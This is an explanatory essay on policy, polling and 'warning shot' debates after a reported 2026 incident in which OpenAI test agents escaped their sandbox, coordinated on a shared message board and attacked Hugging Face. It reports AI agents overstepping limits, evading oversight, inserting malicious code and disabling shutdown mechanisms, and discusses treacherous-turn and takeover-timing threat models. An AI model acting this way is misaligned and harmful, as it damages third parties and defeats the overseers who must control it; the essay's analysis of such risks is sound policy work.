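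OpenAI employees were also less likely to sign than Anthropic employees. A count quoted by thezvi, using LinkedIn figures for company size, put the share at 3.3 per cent for OpenAI and 9.8 per cent for Anthropic. One might expect the opposite if shock at the attack had been the main motive. But this is weak evidence, because Anthropic had been calling for a pause mechanism since June, and Amodei and several co-founders signed.

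The wording still let readers connect the letter with the attack. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone, objected to the phrase "address emerging risks". Soares suspected that readers would think of models breaking out of test environments, while signatories had in mind future systems that could replace humanity. thezvi agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but thought it was the right choice because it let people sign without agreeing on how large the danger was.

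### A bill older than the attack it cited

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, announced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Lieu cited the attack on Hugging Face as a reason to pass the bill, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). But the text they released is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face first reported an attack, as Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out.

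The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require large developers to keep the technical ability to stop or restrict their models, and to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning about it. The department could then order a response, up to a full shutdown. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

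The attack on Hugging Face probably would not have counted as a covered incident. Such an incident can be a loss of control, a model hiding its actions from a monitor, interference with a shutdown, or unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. All of these must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test. A government lawyer could argue that the testing ended once the agents left the test environment. The bill's definition of red-teaming supports that argument because it requires a controlled environment, but the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI would have had a reasonable argument for not reporting the attack.

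The bill might more easily have covered the message board that agents set up in May, because they set it up during training, which the exemption does not mention. The bill could therefore have required a report about this early warning but not about the attack.

OpenAI also had an off switch. Its staff could have stopped the test on 27 June but advised that there was no need to. A federal order could have overruled them only if the department had known about the problem.

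Two other provisions fit the case better. The department could demand documents and testimony. A company under an emergency order would also have to preserve the model's weights and its records of what the model did, which investigators would need to rerun an incident. Rep. Ted Lieu's office says the bill would preserve forensic records "so we actually learn from failures". But the bill requires this only after an emergency order, which the department can issue only after a covered incident.

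### A closer match, written in June

Moran had already introduced a bill much better suited to the attack, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The draft is dated 23 June, four weeks before OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would require developers to tell the Secretary of Commerce within seven days about a model that appeared to be evading human oversight, getting round safeguards or obtaining unauthorised access to systems, even if nobody had been hurt.

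Its exception for tests applies only if the test was designed to elicit the behaviour in question, the model is not in production use, and the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do in deployment. ExploitGym would probably not meet the first condition, because it was a test of hacking skill.

The bill would also require developers to report near misses, meaning serious events that were reasonably likely to happen and were prevented only by luck or someone else's actions. Mythos 5's attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project nearly fit this description, because the maintainer refused the code and no technical barrier would have stopped it otherwise. Anthropic could still have argued that the risk to public safety was not serious enough to require a report.

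In return, the bill would protect companies that report. Courts could not admit a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and governments could not use the information in it to regulate or punish that developer. Anyone who established the same facts independently could still use them. American law gives similar protection to companies that report cyberattacks.

If the bill had been in force, a report on the 27 June alert would have been due by 4 July, still before the attack. As with the original RAISE Act, this assumes that OpenAI's staff would have recognised the alert as reportable.

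### The proposals before Congress in December

*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news site Transformer, compared three more ambitious federal proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They would not override stronger state laws, and none had become law by 4 December.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, responds most directly to what happened in July. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Had the draft been law, OpenAI could not have argued in its defense that nobody at the company wanted the attack. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. An evaluator at OpenAI might have heard about the message board in May, but only with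 access to the right teams, since even the leaders of OpenAI's incident response had not heard about it then.

Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if Congress had passed it in December 2026, they would not have applied until mid-2028. The draft would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. The July attack is weaker evidence for that power than for liability, because better isolation and a decision to stop the test in June could have prevented it without slowing AI development.

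Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This requirement would not have prevented the attack, because nearly all the agents ran on an unreleased model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

The incidents have so far mainly produced investigations, voluntary commitments and drafts. State laws on frontier AI do bind companies, but legislators in California and New York passed theirs in 2025, and the governor of Illinois signed that state's law in the same month as the attack.

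### What the polls show

Large majorities of Americans were worried about the pace of AI before July. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) cites a poll from August 2023 in which most voters preferred to slow it down. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) found similar support two years later. The best comparison of opinion before and after the disclosure uses two polls by YouGov for The Economist, one reported in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) and the other by YouGov (2026).

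| When | Who answered | What they were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 (YouGov) | Voters | Slowing down AI development | 72% preferred it |
| 30 July to 4 August 2025 (Verasight) | 1,509 adults | A temporary pause on AI that outperforms humans at most tasks, until regulations are stronger | 67% in favour, 16% opposed |
| Published 14 May 2026 (Economist/YouGov) | US adults | The pace of AI development | 71% said too fast |
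| 25 to 27 July 2026 (Economist/YouGov) | 1,559 adult citizens | The pace at which AI is advancing | 63% said too quickly, 24% about right, 2% too slowly |
| September 2026 (AP-NORC) | US adults | The pace of AI development | 64% said too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

The share of people who thought AI was moving too fast was therefore eight points lower a few days after the disclosure than in May. If the two YouGov samples were about the same size, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 3.3 × √2, or 4.7 points, so chance alone probably does not explain the drop. A small change in the question's wording or answer options might. The figures give no sign that the attack alarmed many people who had not been worried before, but they do not show that it reassured people either. The share could have risen, since 37 per cent of people in July did not say that AI was advancing too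 quickly.

Four days may also have been too short for the news to spread. But AP-NORC's September result was almost the same as YouGov's in July. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a poll in which only half of voters said AI was moving too fast. Different organisations ran these polls, so the results should not be read as a trend.

The incidents might have made people care more about AI without changing their positions, and a question about whether AI is developing too fast would not detect this. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). These results are consistent with concern about agents escaping, but also with concern about jobs. A truck driver whom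 Ortutay and Sanders interviewed worried mainly about self-driving trucks.

Support for regulation was also high beforehand. In June, voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78 to 14 per cent, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The institute campaigns for such rules, and a choice between standards and no regulation tends to favour standards. But support that high leaves little room for an incident to raise it much further.

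The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the same questions to about 1,300 adults in February and March and again between 16 June and 19 July. Both rounds ended before OpenAI's disclosure, so they give a good baseline for a third round, which could better test whether opinion has changed since then.

The survey for Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) ran from 5 July to 1 August, so researchers could compare answers given before the 21 July disclosure with later ones. If the 5,154 responses arrived evenly, about 2,200 came on or after 21 July, enough to detect a change of roughly three percentage points. Researchers would have to adjust for any other differences between early and late respondents.

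Neither comparison could isolate the effect of reading about an incident, because none of these polls randomly assigned people to read either an account of the attack or an unrelated article before asking them about regulation. The wording of the account would probably matter too, since Tinsley and colleagues found that people take near misses more seriously when the description stresses how close the harm came. Booth wrote that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. Readers might react differently to an article that instead stressed Hugging Face's statement that it had found no tampering with its public models.

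### Cause or occasion

An incident caused a political step if, without it, the step would have come later, taken another form or not happened at all. It was merely an occasion for the step if it gave people a good moment to promote what they were going to do anyway.

The Hugging Face attack seems to have given the Kill Switch Act's sponsors an occasion to promote the bill more than it shaped the bill's contents. The dates show that they had written it before they could have known who was behind the attack. Congress rewrote the drug bills of 1938 and 1962 in response to disasters, but the draft that Lieu and Moran released in July had an exemption that arguably covered the attack they were citing. If a later version drops that exemption, that would be good evidence that the incident shaped the bill.

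The demand for a slowdown also had other sources. Axios traces it to several announcements, beginning in April, when Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find security flaws that had gone unnoticed for almost two decades. In June Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code. Abilities like these were improving whether or not any agent escaped, and the employees gave automated research as the reason for their letter.

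Government action was another competing influence. In June the Commerce Department issued export controls that temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models (Roll Call, 2026). Lieu cited both the attack and the White House's restrictions on new models when he argued for the Kill Switch Act. Politico noted that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on US technology. Foreign governments worried that Washington could cut off models they relied on, a different fear from losing control of an agent.

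A change of position is stronger evidence that an incident had an effect, especially when the change disadvantages whoever makes it. OpenAI's reversal on regulation in California is an example, because in August it asked the state to require monitoring for the kind of failure it had just suffered. thezvi described a similar change of mind. Before the attack, he had thought it was too early to force AI companies to slow down, but afterwards he thought OpenAI in particular might need to halt until it had fixed its problems. People can misremember or exaggerate what changed their minds, but both changes were specific to the incident.

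The best evidence of the attack's influence is Anthropic's search of its own test records, which came two days after OpenAI's disclosure. No other explanation fits that timing nearly as well. In Congress, the attack certainly provided an example and probably added some urgency, but showing that it won votes would require finding legislators who opposed a bill before July and supported it afterwards.

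### Ordinary security failures

Some critics think people on all sides of the debate misdescribed what happened. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety contractor for OpenAI, told Booth that sandboxes, the isolated environments in which companies test software, are "notoriously insecure". OpenAI's sandbox was never fully sealed, because agents could connect to a service for downloading software. Khlaaf has audited systems for nuclear plants, which often physically disconnect critical computers from the internet.

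Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, compared the attack to a virus escaping from a laboratory because of weak controls. Ahmed (2026), an editor at Fortune, objected to the phrase "going rogue" and argued that companies should have set safe limits for their models. Goncalves De Oliviera, in *What do the latest "rogue AI" security incidents mean for businesses?*, was also sceptical of the "rogue" story but thought the incidents could be a turning point in how organisations see AI risk.

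These critics are right that the most immediate remedy is a test environment with no route to the internet, which would have protected Hugging Face regardless of the agents' goals. The weak barrier explains how the agents got out, but it doesn't explain why they attacked a company after writing that this was outside their task. It explains even less about the British test, where the internet connection was deliberate.

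The security reading also does not imply that governments should do less. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of exaggerated claims about AI, told PBS that companies should have to follow evolving best practices, such as monitoring agents and checking that sandboxes work, and should be criminally liable if they fail to do so and cause harm (Brangham, 2026). Someone who thinks the agents were merely faulty software could therefore support much of the SAFE AI Act, though that reading gives no particular reason to slow down AI research.

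### Present harms and regulatory capture

Another objection is that dramatic stories about escaping agents distract from harm that AI already does. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors made this argument in 2023 in response to an earlier open letter calling for a pause. They wanted attention on the exploitation of workers, the use of people's data without consent, and the concentration of power in a few companies. Newport wrote in *Has AI Gone Rogue?* (2026) that the summer's main AI story should probably have been the AI companies' uncertain finances.

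The Kill Switch Act gives Gebru and Bender's argument some support. A false entry about drug use in a medical record, like Rebecca Green's, would fall far below the Act's threshold of ten deaths or $100 million in damage, and most of the harms they listed would also fall outside the Act. The polls support their argument less, because the public rated protecting workers about as highly as keeping AI under human control. People can evidently worry about both, although Congress may have time for only one major AI bill.

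In November Amodei published a plan for legislation that included outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and government power to block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself.

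The suspicion is reasonable, because Altman said OpenAI had helped word the employees' letter, and established companies can afford compliance staff more easily than new rivals can. But a waiting period and a power to block training would most restrict the companies with the strongest models, including Amodei's. The Kill Switch Act would also spare small companies, since it would apply only to those earning at least $500 million a year from AI. Of the bill's provisions, the exemption for structured testing would help large developers most.

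## The arguments for and against relying on warning shots

In August 2026, OpenAI called its agents' attack on Hugging Face a "warning shot", a term that people worried about AI had been debating for years. A ship's crew fires a warning shot to miss on purpose, but in AI the shot is usually an accident that people hope will frighten others into stopping. A glossary entry, *What is a "warning shot"?*, defines it as an event caused by AI that greatly increases concern about existential risk, which is roughly the risk that AI will kill everyone or permanently take control of the future from humans.

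According to the entry, the term "warning shot" entered the field's literature through Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (paulfchristiano, 2019), which also gave a reason to doubt that such events can be relied on. The essay describes a world that depends on automated systems, some of which occasionally fail badly. For example, an automated company might take its customers' money and disappear. People would understand the danger in general, but nobody would know how large it was, and prevention might be expensive, so Christiano thought society might not respond "until we have a clear warning shot". He added that if people were good at stopping small failures, there might be no medium-sized ones to learn from.

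People disagree about what counts as a warning shot. Some reserve the term for a global catastrophe, while others would include a test result or even a persuasive book. One strict definition requires the event to change the minds of more than half of those who had dismissed the risk. COVID-19 might not meet that definition as a warning about worse pandemics. Some of the disagreement about whether warning shots are likely is about how strictly to define them.

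### What people hope for

The ideal warning shot would be clear enough to persuade people, small enough to survive and early enough to leave time for a response. There is some reason to hope for one, because governments seldom accept large, certain sacrifices to avoid a danger they know only from arguments. After a real failure, legislators depend less on other people's claims, and engineers have something concrete to study.

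An event that everybody sees may also make people less embarrassed to act. Grace (2021) discusses Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that there will be no "fire alarm" for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believes a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave the building. In a 1968 experiment that supports this idea, Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke, compared with 10 per cent of those sitting with two actors who ignored it.

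Grace disputes the conclusion, arguing that people often ignore real fire alarms and often act on other risks without an alarm, as evidence builds up and a few people speak early at the risk of looking foolish. The employees' letter of July 2026 is an example of people acting without an alarm. It had more than 1,200 signatures within a day, so no single employee had to look like the only person worried.

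Early writers on AI risk often assumed that there would be no warning, because a capable AI with hostile aims would behave well until it was strong enough to win. This possibility is known as a treacherous turn. It now looks less certain, because companies replace their models every few months, and a model that expects to be replaced has a reason to act before it is strong enough. Current models are also very good at some tasks and poor at others, so a model might overestimate its chances and fail in public.

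A calculation makes early failures look likely. Suppose 1,000 hostile AI systems each estimate how many years of preparation they need to defeat humanity. The right answer is ten years, and their estimates vary around it with a standard deviation of two years. The lowest estimate is typically about three and a half years, so the first system to attack will be badly unprepared.

But this depends on the systems making their mistakes independently. Copies of one model would tend to make the same mistake, and nearly all the agents in the July attack were copies of one model that coordinated through a shared message board. If the 1,000 systems reached one joint estimate, no overconfident outlier would expose the others.

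### Multiplying the chances

Relying on warning shots works only if a suitable event happens in time, people recognise what it means, and governments or companies respond effectively. As an invented example, suppose the chance of a suitable event happening in time is 60 per cent, the chance that people then recognise what it means is 50 per cent, and the chance of an effective response if they do is 30 per cent. The chance of success is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 9 per cent.

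With these numbers, better preparation would help more than a higher chance of the event. Doubling the chance of an effective response would raise the total to 18 per cent, while making the event certain would raise it only to 15 per cent.

Some advocates of halting AI development divide the steps further. To be recognised, an event should be vivid, sudden and surprising, and people should blame AI for it. To lead to restrictions, it should turn people against further AI development, and somebody should have a workable policy ready. Few of the disasters that people usually imagine would meet all these conditions:

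- A pandemic that a terrorist started with AI's help would be vivid, but investigators might never establish that AI was involved, just as they have not settled the origin of COVID-19.
- A military that won a battle because of AI would impress its rivals, who would probably want more AI.
- A cyberattack that cut off electricity or fuel would be easy to notice. It might also persuade governments to buy AI for defence.

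Long lists of conditions can make success look less likely than it is. Eight conditions with a 70 per cent chance each have a combined chance of only 6 per cent if they are independent. These conditions are not independent, because a vivid event is also more likely to be sudden and surprising, and an angry public makes politicians look harder for a policy. Anyone using this method has to estimate each chance assuming the earlier conditions have been met.

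There may also be more than one event. In the example, each event that occurs has a 15 per cent chance of leading to an effective response. If the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one of five events leads to an effective response would be 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56 per cent. But the outcomes may not be independent. If the first response fails because no international agreement is possible, the next four will probably fail for the same reason. People may also get used to such events and no longer be surprised by the fifth.

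### Why a warning may fail

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that humanity has already ignored several warnings. Around 2010, people sometimes said that the world would take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. By August 2025 models had done both in tests, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe the response as "a collective shrug". Each result was easy to dismiss because the tests were artificial and the models misbehaved only some of the time, and a slightly better attempt the next day would no longer be news.

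Their description fits 2025 better than 2026. The attack on Hugging Face led to hearings, bills and an outside investigation, though not to a major new law.

Yudkowsky and Soares also have an objection that does not depend on public indifference. They think a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop. Any disaster that humanity survived would therefore probably involve a weaker system, and people might learn the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist tricked a chatbot into helping to make a biological weapon, AI companies could say that the chatbot had been too stupid to notice the trick and that the remedy was a smarter one. The supplement compares this to the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, as some officials had already wanted to do, although that government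 was largely unrelated to the attacks. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that politicians could use a minor AI disaster in the same way to ban superintelligence, but only if people in government were ready.

The first part of that objection assumes that AI will go from containable to unbeatable with little in between. If progress is gradual, failed attempts by systems of intermediate ability are more likely. The danger of learning the wrong lesson remains whether progress is gradual or sudden.

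Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, argues in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* that a disaster persuades only people who already know how to interpret it. She imagines an AI that runs intensive care equipment and kills several thousand patients across many hospitals because it has decided that this would reduce cost and suffering. The first reports would come from one hospital at a time. One hospital would blame a power cut, another a faulty software update, and lawyers would offer whatever explanation protected their clients. By the time investigators found the cause, much of the public would have lost interest.

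The scenario is invented, but the near boarding of the Chinese ship also took months to become public. Elmore's positive example is the release of ChatGPT, which led her to leave her job and start campaigning. She had studied how computers process language and had firm views on what they could not do, so she immediately understood the significance of one that could hold a conversation. Most of the hundreds of millions of people who saw the same product simply started using it.

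A comment under Elmore's post quotes the essayist Gwern, who argues that early warning shots will look amateurish, like a small child's threat to kill someone, which adults laugh at. After a near miss, people can conclude either that they were nearly killed or that the danger was exaggerated because nothing happened. Gwern gives the example of the Cold War, whose many nuclear near misses some people find reassuring. Dillon and Tinsley found the same tendency in their experiments at NASA.

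People may also hear different versions of the same event. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* asks whether a society can still respond to a warning when algorithms show each political group its own version of the news. These differences would matter most if the facts were in dispute. OpenAI itself confirmed the July attack, so people could disagree about what it meant but had little reason to doubt that it happened.

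Some direct evidence on what would change sceptics' minds comes from a 2024 study in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who strongly disagreed about AI risk. The sceptics put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at about 0.1 per cent. They said they would raise it to only 0.25 per cent after a series of escalating incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion in damage. Evidence that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown would raise their estimate more, to 1 per cent.

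These were a few people's guesses about how they would react, and a real disaster might affect them more than they expected. Their answers are also defensible, since a system can kill many people without being able to kill everyone. But the answers suggest that the number of deaths may matter less to informed sceptics than whether the event bears on the step in the argument they doubt.

### How a scare could speed up a race

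A warning shot could make things worse. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses game theory to argue that a warning shot alone would not change the basic dynamics of a race to build artificial general intelligence. In its model, the winner takes nearly everything, and a disaster hurts both the winner and the loser.

A simplified version shows the reasoning. A company believes that its own system would be safe with probability *p* and its rival's with probability *q*. Winning is worth *W*, losing is worth nothing and a disaster costs *D*. Going first is then worth *pW* − (1 − *p*)*D* to the company, and letting the rival go first is worth −(1 − *q*)*D*. The advantage of going first is the difference between them:

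*pW* + (*p* − *q*)*D*

If the company thinks both systems are equally safe, *D* drops out of the formula, so learning that a disaster would be worse gives it no reason to wait. If it thinks its own system is safer, a higher *D* makes going first more attractive. With *p* = 0.9, *q* = 0.8 and *W* = 100, raising *D* from 100 to 1,000 raises the advantage of going first from 100 to 190. The rival may be making the same calculation, believing that its own system is the safer one.

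But the calculation assumes that one of them will build the system. Suppose they could instead sign an enforceable agreement not to build it, which is worth 0 to each. Going first is worth 80 when *D* is 100, so the company prefers to build, but it is worth −10 when *D* is 1,000, so the company then prefers the agreement. The same scare that encourages a race when no agreement is available therefore discourages one when an agreement is possible. *Strategic Preemption* likewise concludes that a warning shot would work only if it led governments to change the incentives, for example by making developers liable for harm.

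The Senate held a hearing on "rogue" AI agents on 30 September 2026. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that senators were split over whether slowing AI down would give China the lead.

Rules written in a hurry could also slow careful developers more than reckless ones, because the strictest rules would probably come from the places that already worry most about safety. Research might move abroad or become more secretive. A law that controlled only the release of models would give companies a reason to keep their strongest models for internal use. These are good reasons to cover internal use and seek international agreements, but weaker reasons to oppose rules in general, since it is difficult to move a large AI company's staff and data centres.

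### Why the hope survives these objections

An event can get attention without killing anyone. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* gives the example of the Soviet satellite Sputnik, which harmed nobody when it was launched in 1957. Within a year the United States had founded NASA and passed a law to fund science education. But a government may also respond to an alarming technology by building more of it, as happened after Sputnik.

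The Colonial Pipeline attack is a better precedent for restrictions. In May 2021 criminals locked the company's computers and demanded a ransom. The company shut down a pipeline that supplied much of the fuel for the eastern United States, and drivers queued for petrol. About three weeks later the government issued its first mandatory cybersecurity rules for pipelines. Officials could act so fast partly because an agency already had the legal power to write such rules. Nobody in the United States has comparable authority over the training of AI models.

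Elmore thinks a warning can persuade people, but only in proportion to how well they were prepared for it, so campaigners have to do the same work whether or not one comes. This agrees with Birkland's finding that disasters lead to new policy when organised groups and ready ideas already exist. Campaigners can prepare by drafting laws and building relationships with officials who will be busy when something happens, though the AI Kill Switch Act shows that a bill written beforehand may not fit the event.

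Politicians, companies and researchers could also state in advance which events would change their minds and what they would then do. This would make it harder to explain an event away afterwards. Such commitments would have to be specific, because people can argue about whether almost any incident is the one they meant. If the people who said in 2010 that a lying AI would be decisive had written down what kind of lie, how often and in what setting, others could now check whether it had happened.

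Some campaigners reply that comparing AI with pandemics or industrial accidents is misleading. Politicians could usually wait for such disasters to happen before acting because their own lives were not at stake. If a single AI incident could kill everyone, politicians who understood this would treat the risk like that of war. Governments grasped the importance of nuclear weapons before anyone detonated one, and after the Second World War both the United States and the Soviet Union at least claimed to want nuclear disarmament.

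The comparison with nuclear weapons is good evidence that governments can act without a disaster, but poor evidence that they will act with restraint. Governments did take nuclear weapons seriously in advance, but the United States responded by building them first, largely because it feared that Germany would. The disarmament proposals of 1946 failed, and an arms race followed. The comparison is also limited because physicists largely agreed that a bomb might be possible, whereas experts still disagree widely about whether AI could kill everyone.

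### Hoping for accidents, and staging them

Elmore argues that campaigners exist to prevent disasters, and that hoping for one because it would make their work easier is callous.

People who hope for a warning shot often mean only that, if AI is going to fail, they would prefer it to fail early and on a small scale. That is no more callous than hoping a faulty boiler leaks before it explodes. The hope becomes a problem when it affects what people do. Christiano's remark about stopping small failures could tempt researchers to leave minor flaws unfixed, because fixing one may remove a future warning. They would then be accepting harm to real people in return for a political benefit that, in the earlier example, arrived only 15 per cent of the time. The aviation industry does not leave hazards in place to keep pilots alert, and publishing an account of the flaw would preserve much of the evidence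 anyway.

Demonstrations can provide a warning without an accident. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists how to set up controlled scenarios that would serve as convincing warning shots as an open research question. A demonstration that is openly staged is no more deceptive than a car company's crash test. The ethical problems concern how researchers choose what to show.

A critic accused Palisade Research, which ran the Misalignment Bounty, of changing each experiment until the result looked scary and then publishing it. A Palisade staff member replied publicly that this was close but missed something important. He said Palisade looks for results that current models can produce, that bear on a step in its argument about how AI could take over, and that affect non-experts. He added that a summary should be honest enough that nobody who later learns the details feels misled, and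 that Palisade would publish surprising results even if they weakened its political case.

In a typical demonstration, Palisade's staff ask an audience to think for a minute or two about how to solve a simple cipher, then show the reasoning of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 as it finds the answer. An earlier version used a graduate-level maths problem, which impressed people less because they could not follow it. After seeing the cipher solved, people who had insisted that AI could not really think tended to stop raising the objection. This is persuasion, but it is also informative, because it shows the audience evidence against a mistaken belief.

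The critic pointed out that much of Palisade's work before 2025 had little to do with AI taking over. Palisade had removed the safety training from publicly available models and made a browser extension that showed how AI could manipulate what people read. The staff member agreed but said the group had since become more focused. He said Palisade's best-known experiment, in which models disabled a shutdown mechanism, came from a request in a memo for demonstrations of why capable AI might seek power. He thought the result did not really demonstrate this, but Palisade published it because it was surprising. Rajamanoharan and Nanda later traced the models' behavior to confusing instructions.

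Searching for a striking result is risky even when the researchers are honest. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of an experiment on a harmless model, and each has a 5 per cent chance of looking alarming by accident. There is a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one will look alarming. A reader who sees only that version will be misled, even though the report may be accurate. Researchers can reduce the problem by saying how many versions they tried, publishing the unremarkable results and repeating the alarming one with new prompts before they announce it.

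### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

Other people in AI safety worry that the public will stop believing the field if it makes too many alarming claims. Yudkowsky and Soares call a related pattern the "Lemoine effect", after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who said in 2022 that a chatbot was sentient. In this pattern, people rightly dismiss an early alarm because it rests on weak evidence, but by the time better evidence arrives, the subject seems old.

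No good study appears to have measured whether false alarms about AI make people less likely to act on later warnings. The closest evidence comes from weather warnings, and it is mixed. The false alarm over Hurricane Bertha did little to stop people evacuating for the next storm. But the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, who studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, found that expected deaths were 12 to 29 per cent higher when an area's false alarm rate was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between areas).

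Failing to warn people can damage their trust too. In 2015 Joseph Ripberger and colleagues published a survey of people in a tornado-prone region. Those who thought the warning system raised false alarms or missed real tornadoes trusted the National Weather Service less, and people with less trust were less likely to say they would take shelter. An AI researcher who says nothing until the evidence is overwhelming therefore risks losing the public's trust if the harm comes first.

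These findings apply only partly to AI. People learn within the hour whether a tornado warning was right, but a warning that AI could escape human control may remain unresolved for decades, and people may judge it by whether the speaker seems reasonable. Everyone in a county gets tornado warnings from the same agency, whereas companies, campaigners and academics all warn about AI. The public may not distinguish between these groups, so if one exaggerates, the others may lose credibility too.

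When researchers correct an exaggerated story by showing that a frightening result came from a confusing prompt, some people will wrongly conclude that all such results are false. The excuse for Mythos 5's attack, for example, did not hold up when tested. The public can tell these cases apart only if whoever first reports a result states how strong the evidence is.

### When it is honest to use an incident

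Politicians and campaigners cannot always wait for a full investigation. On 22 July, the day after OpenAI's disclosure, *Researchers and policymakers worry about AI models breaking containment* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported calls for regulation and new ways of testing advanced models. The disclosure was enough to justify asking for better isolation and a duty to report such events, but not to explain why the agents had attacked. Anyone who told the public that the agents simply wanted to steal the answers would have had to qualify that claim five weeks later, when Wijk and colleagues reported their findings.

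How much someone needs to know before citing an incident as a warning depends on what they claim and how burdensome their proposed remedy is. A precaution that costs $1 and would prevent a loss of $20 is worth taking if the chance that it is needed is above 5 per cent. If the precaution costs $10, the chance has to be above 50 per cent. Preserving records and searching old logs take little effort and do little harm if the fear turns out to be wrong. Anthropic began searching its test records before anyone had explained the attack, and the search uncovered real intrusions. A long halt to AI development would be a far greater burden. Anyone who cites an incident to support a halt should show that it bears on the danger the halt is meant to prevent, or say openly that the case rests mainly on other evidence.

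At the September hearing, Senator Josh Hawley asked why developers should not be liable for the damage their systems cause. "If you break it, you pay for it," he said (quoted by Liu). It is fair to cite the attack in support of this argument, which requires knowing only whose agents did the damage. Hawley had gone further earlier that month. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that he called decisions by OpenAI's leaders "reckless" and used recent warnings about existential risk to support an inquiry into the company. The attack is good evidence that a leading company failed to contain its agents and that the agents crossed limits they had recognised. Someone who already fears that AI could kill everyone can reasonably find that alarming, but it would be dishonest to present the attack as proof that AI could do so.

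Waiting for better evidence did little harm in this case. The outside investigators reported 36 days after OpenAI's disclosure, and the Senate hearing took place 35 days after that, so senators could read the findings before they questioned anyone. But a rule that nobody should speak until all the facts are known can benefit the company that controls the evidence. Critics who waited for OpenAI's separate review of the early alerts, for example, might have waited indefinitely.

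The most defensible early demand is therefore often for an investigation. Toh (2026) argues in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* that the government should evaluate systemic failures with a view to meaningful regulation. A lawsuit can also bring out evidence. The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group asked for a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems, rather than for money. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". If the case goes ahead, the group will have to support its account of the attack with evidence that OpenAI can challenge.

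Anyone who cites an incident early takes on a duty to correct their account if the explanation changes. Anthropic published its first explanation in July and withdrew part of it about a month later. A company that had quoted the July version to show that the models were harmless, or a campaigner who had quoted it to show that the company was merely careless, would have needed to issue a correction too.
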